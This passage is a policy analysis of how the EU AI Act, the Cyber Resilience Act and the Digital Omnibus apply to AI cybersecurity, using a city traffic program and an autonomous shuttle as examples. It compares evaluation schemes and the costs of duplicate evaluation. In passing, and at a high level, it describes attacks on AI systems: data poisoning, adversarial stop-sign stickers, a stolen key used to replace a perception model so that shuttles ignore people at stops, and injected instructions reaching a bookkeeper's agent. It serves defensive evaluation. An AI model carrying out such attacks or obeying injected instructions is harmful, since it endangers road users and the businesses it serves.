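Suppose a company sells a city an AI program that sets diversions and speed limits from the traffic control centre. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), a summary by the European transport partnership ERTICO, gives traffic management infrastructure as an example of the AI Act's sensitive uses. The Cyber Resilience Act also applies, because the program is a connected software product.

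The company can meet both cybersecurity duties together under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, on three conditions:

1. The product meets that Act's security requirements.
2. The company's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet its requirements.
3. The declaration of conformity shows that the product achieves the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act.

Under the third condition, the company cannot rely on ordinary software security and ignore poisoned data. But the condition refers back to Article 15, which requires only an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. Until a standard specifies that level, the two Acts together define it no more precisely than the AI Act alone.

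The omnibus repeated the rule in the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* (2026), the new clause applies from 2 August 2026. The main duties that the clause connects begin on 2 and 11 December 2027.

Meeting the three conditions does not establish that a system is accurate or robust. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* finds that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance, so the boundary between them is narrow. Low sun blinding a traffic camera is a robustness problem, while someone blinding it with a laser is a cybersecurity problem. The company would have to cover both, even if it could use the same equipment to test for each.

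The assessment normally follows the AI Act's procedure. Of the sensitive uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, so the traffic program's developer would check its own work. The Cyber Resilience Act makes an exception for products it classes as important or critical. If the AI Act would let developers assess these products themselves, the Cyber Resilience Act's procedure applies to the cybersecurity part. Without this exception, a firewall's maker might avoid an outside assessment because the firewall also counted as high-risk AI.

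The omnibus could leave the traffic program outside Article 15 for longer. If the company lawfully sold the first copy before 2 December 2027, later copies of the same type generally remain exempt until the design changes significantly. It is uncertain whether monthly retraining counts as a significant change. Systems for public authorities, which would include one for a city, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

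The company could also argue that its AI only improves traffic flow, since the omnibus does not count systems used solely for efficiency as safety components. But this exclusion does not apply if a failure would endanger health or safety. The company would therefore have to show that false diversions or speed limits could not cause an accident, which seems difficult for a program that guides driverless shuttles.

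### Leaving AI to each sector

The AI Act divides product laws into two groups. High-risk AI in products covered by the first group, such as medical devices, must meet the Act's requirements directly. Vehicles fall under the second group, to which only the rules on classification, real-world testing and changes to other laws currently apply fully under the omnibus. Article 15 therefore does not bind the shuttle's manufacturer directly.

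The AI Act's high-risk requirements can still affect the shuttle through vehicle law. The European Commission's *Article 107* page reproduces an addition to the vehicle approval regulation that requires the Commission to take these requirements, including Article 15, into account when it adopts certain further rules about AI safety components. The European Commission's *Article 109* page has a matching addition to the regulation on general vehicle safety. Both additions have applied since 27 July 2026. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) had accordingly told its readers to expect specific rules for the car industry after the Act's general ones.

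Vehicles belong to the group that the amended Act exempts from the direct duties. ERTICO lists vehicle safety components among the products that the high-risk duties will cover from August 2028, but the Act does not support that.

The Cyber Resilience Act also excludes products covered by the regulation on general vehicle safety. The shuttle vehicle's cybersecurity therefore depends mainly on type approval and UN Regulation 155, while other parts of the service come under different laws.

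| Product | AI Act's Article 15 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle vehicle | Only through future vehicle rules | Excluded |
| Roadside unit without AI | Does not apply | From 11 December 2027 |
| AI traffic program, if high-risk | Directly, from 2 December 2027 | From 11 December 2027 |
| Medical device with high-risk AI | Directly, from 2 August 2028 | Excluded |
| Driverless forestry machine | Through machinery rules, by 2 August 2028 | From 11 December 2027 |
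| Certified aircraft equipment | Only through future aviation rules | Excluded |

Supporters of sector schemes can argue that only people who know the complete product can judge whether an attack matters. Sign memory supports this, because tests of the perception model alone would miss its effect. A vehicle authority can test the whole car and refuse approval if it fails. The manufacturer also deals with an authority it already knows instead of a second one for the AI.

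A sector's rules may take years to include threats that AI researchers already understand, as the gaps in UN Regulation 155 suggest. Articles 107 and 109 now require the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules, but not to adopt them. Under the omnibus, sector laws are only expected to incorporate these requirements "in due course".

The omnibus treats machinery more strictly than vehicles. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that disagreement over the list of product laws delayed a deal expected in late April 2026. In the final text, legislators moved machinery into the same group as vehicles, but required the Commission to add the AI requirements to machinery law, where they must apply by 2 August 2028. Unlike a shuttle manufacturer, the manufacturer of a driverless forestry machine therefore has a date to prepare for.

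In the meantime, member states may allow real-world testing of AI in vehicles to check whether it meets the AI Act's requirements. They must first adopt a framework for these tests and notify the Commission. PRISSMA's first phase, an experimental service that evaluators expect to fail, would suit this option.

### ENISA's three layers

Polemi and Praça's framework combines elements of all three positions. Its first layer covers general security for the infrastructure that hosts the AI, such as risk management and access control. The second covers the AI itself, including its data, models and life cycle, in any industry. The third adds practices for particular sectors. For the shuttle, passwords at the training site would belong to the first layer, checks for poisoned images to the second, and tests at a real stop sign to the third.

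The order follows the report's advice to start with existing practice and add what is missing. It also lets an organisation use general and sector rules together instead of choosing between them. For example, a hospital and a shuttle company could share the first two layers and differ only in the third.

However, an attack can cross the layers. In the first layer, malicious code in a software library could steal a developer's access key. The attacker could then use that key to replace the perception model in the second layer. In the third layer, the new model could make shuttles ignore people waiting at stops. If a different team checks each layer, all three may do their work properly and still miss how the problems are connected.

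The framework's layers organise practices but do not assign responsibilities to evaluators. If a general AI assessor approves a model and the transport authority's test vehicle then runs a stop sign, the transport authority, as the third-layer evaluator, would need the power to withdraw the approval for the scheme to work, because only tests at that layer show what happens on the road.

### The shuttle under each position

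In practice, the positions overlap. The table below compares simplified versions, in which each position is the only one a country has adopted.

| | Horizontal scheme | Extended IT schemes | Sector scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates the shuttle? | Assessors approved for AI | Security laboratories and site auditors | Vehicle authorities and the bodies approved by STRMTG |
| Against what? | Article 15 and prEN 18282, once published | Security targets with an AI module, plus the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements | Vehicle rules, UN Regulation 155 and the service's safety files |
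| Relabelled training images | Covered directly | Covered by site audits and checks on data integrity | Covered only as software altered before an update |
| Sticker on a stop sign | Tested on the model, but not necessarily on the vehicle | Tested if the AI module requires attacks on the model | Could be tested on the vehicle, but no specific rule requires it |
| Replayed radio warning | Outside an AI-specific standard | Covered in the communication units | Covered in the vehicle, less clearly at the roadside |
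| Main duplication | General security checks by AI and IT evaluators | Each product's paperwork repeats facts about shared sites and components | Each sector tests the same bought model |

A horizontal scheme would examine the model most closely but leave much of the service to other evaluations. The draft standard excludes conventional cybersecurity, so the town would need another evaluation for radio messages and staff accounts. Both sets of evaluators would probably visit the training site, one to examine the data and the other to examine access to it.

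Extended IT schemes would cover more of PRISSMA's perimeter, because they already deal with products and sites. They would work best against the annotator and replayed messages, and least well against the sticker, especially if the AI module left out most attacks on the model, as some designers propose.

Of the three schemes, only a sector scheme naturally leads to putting a vehicle on the road. But even a single shuttle can involve several authorities. The vehicle authority approves the vehicle, STRMTG's approved bodies review the service, and the city runs its own traffic control centre. If each assumes another has examined the training data, a sector scheme can leave the same gap as a general one.

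All three versions could also miss the combined clock and replay attack, which involves no AI and might not show up in a vehicle test unless the tester thought to change the clock. Assigning someone to test the complete service therefore matters more here than the scheme's label.

### How much of AI security is common?

The published lists of attacks suggest that AI systems in different sectors face many of the same attacks. PRISSMA, NIST and Article 15 all include poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality, although their purposes differ. The ways to protect a training site are also similar across sectors.

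Lists of attack types do not show that the same tests will work in every sector. Wang and colleagues' attacks mostly failed on commercial cars, though some worked every time. If success varies this much between cars, the result of a general test is unlikely to hold across cars, hospitals and software agents. The case for common rules is therefore stronger for how a model is developed than for how it behaves in service.

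The bookkeeper's agent supports the same division. Injected instructions can affect agents in any business, so developers can share test methods. But each firm has to decide which payments its agent may make, and an accounting firm and an electricity company would set very different limits.

### Who has the expertise?

AI specialists know how to attack models, while sector evaluators know how the complete product works. Assessors may need both kinds of knowledge, and the omnibus reflects this in its new codes, which define what an assessment body may examine. One set of codes covers product laws and biometric uses, and another covers AI technologies. For instance, a body that assesses a medical scanner could need both the code for medical devices and the code for AI that processes images and video.

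Vehicles have no product code, because the codes cover only the laws to which the AI Act applies directly. Software agents have no technology code of their own either, because "agentic AI" shares one with other emerging technologies that the remaining codes do not cover. An approved body might therefore have experience with one of those technologies but not with agents.

Evidence about expertise is limited. Polemi and Praça surveyed national authorities and found that their readiness to monitor and enforce AI cybersecurity was low, but that was in 2023. The omnibus cites delays in setting up national assessment systems as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. It also lets suitable bodies that already assess regulated products examine AI in their own field if they apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This indicates that legislators expect to find evaluators soonest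 among these bodies, but it is little evidence of whether they can find a backdoor in a model.

It would be more useful for a country to give an AI laboratory and a vehicle laboratory the same shuttle and equal time, then compare the weaknesses they find. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Until someone does, a joint team is the safer choice for products that can kill people, even though it costs more.

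### What does duplicate evaluation cost?

The omnibus describes the burden of complying with the AI Act as heavier than expected, but its reasons include no figure for duplicate evaluation. Koutidis and colleagues provide limited evidence from their pilot, where most of the gaps were in the documentation. The safeguard existed, but the team had not approved a policy or filed the evidence. For a product like theirs, a second scheme might mean more paperwork than new testing. A less security-conscious developer could face far more technical work.

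The saving from a shared evaluation depends on how many sectors use the product and how much of the work is common to them. Suppose a full evaluation takes *T* days in each of *n* sectors, and evaluators could do a share *c* of it once for everyone. Each sector would then spend *r* days checking that the shared results apply to its own product. The number of days saved is

(n − 1) · c · T − n · r

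A developer might sell the same perception model for shuttles, forestry machines and warehouse robots. If a full evaluation takes 25 days, evaluating the model separately for each sector takes 75 days. If 40% of the evaluation is common to all three sectors, doing that part only once saves 20 days. Checking the shared results takes three days per sector, so the net saving is 11 days. If only 20% is common, the net saving is one day. For a model used only in shuttles, a separate shared evaluation adds three days.

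These figures are illustrative, but they show why companies can reasonably disagree. A vendor with customers in many industries benefits most from a horizontal scheme, while a shuttle manufacturer that trains its own model may see it as only an extra step. The calculation also omits the value of having a second laboratory repeat a test, which is worth paying for if it finds a backdoor that the first one missed. Schemes should therefore start by sharing documents and routine checks, and be more cautious about cutting independent attack tests on the parts that can move a vehicle.
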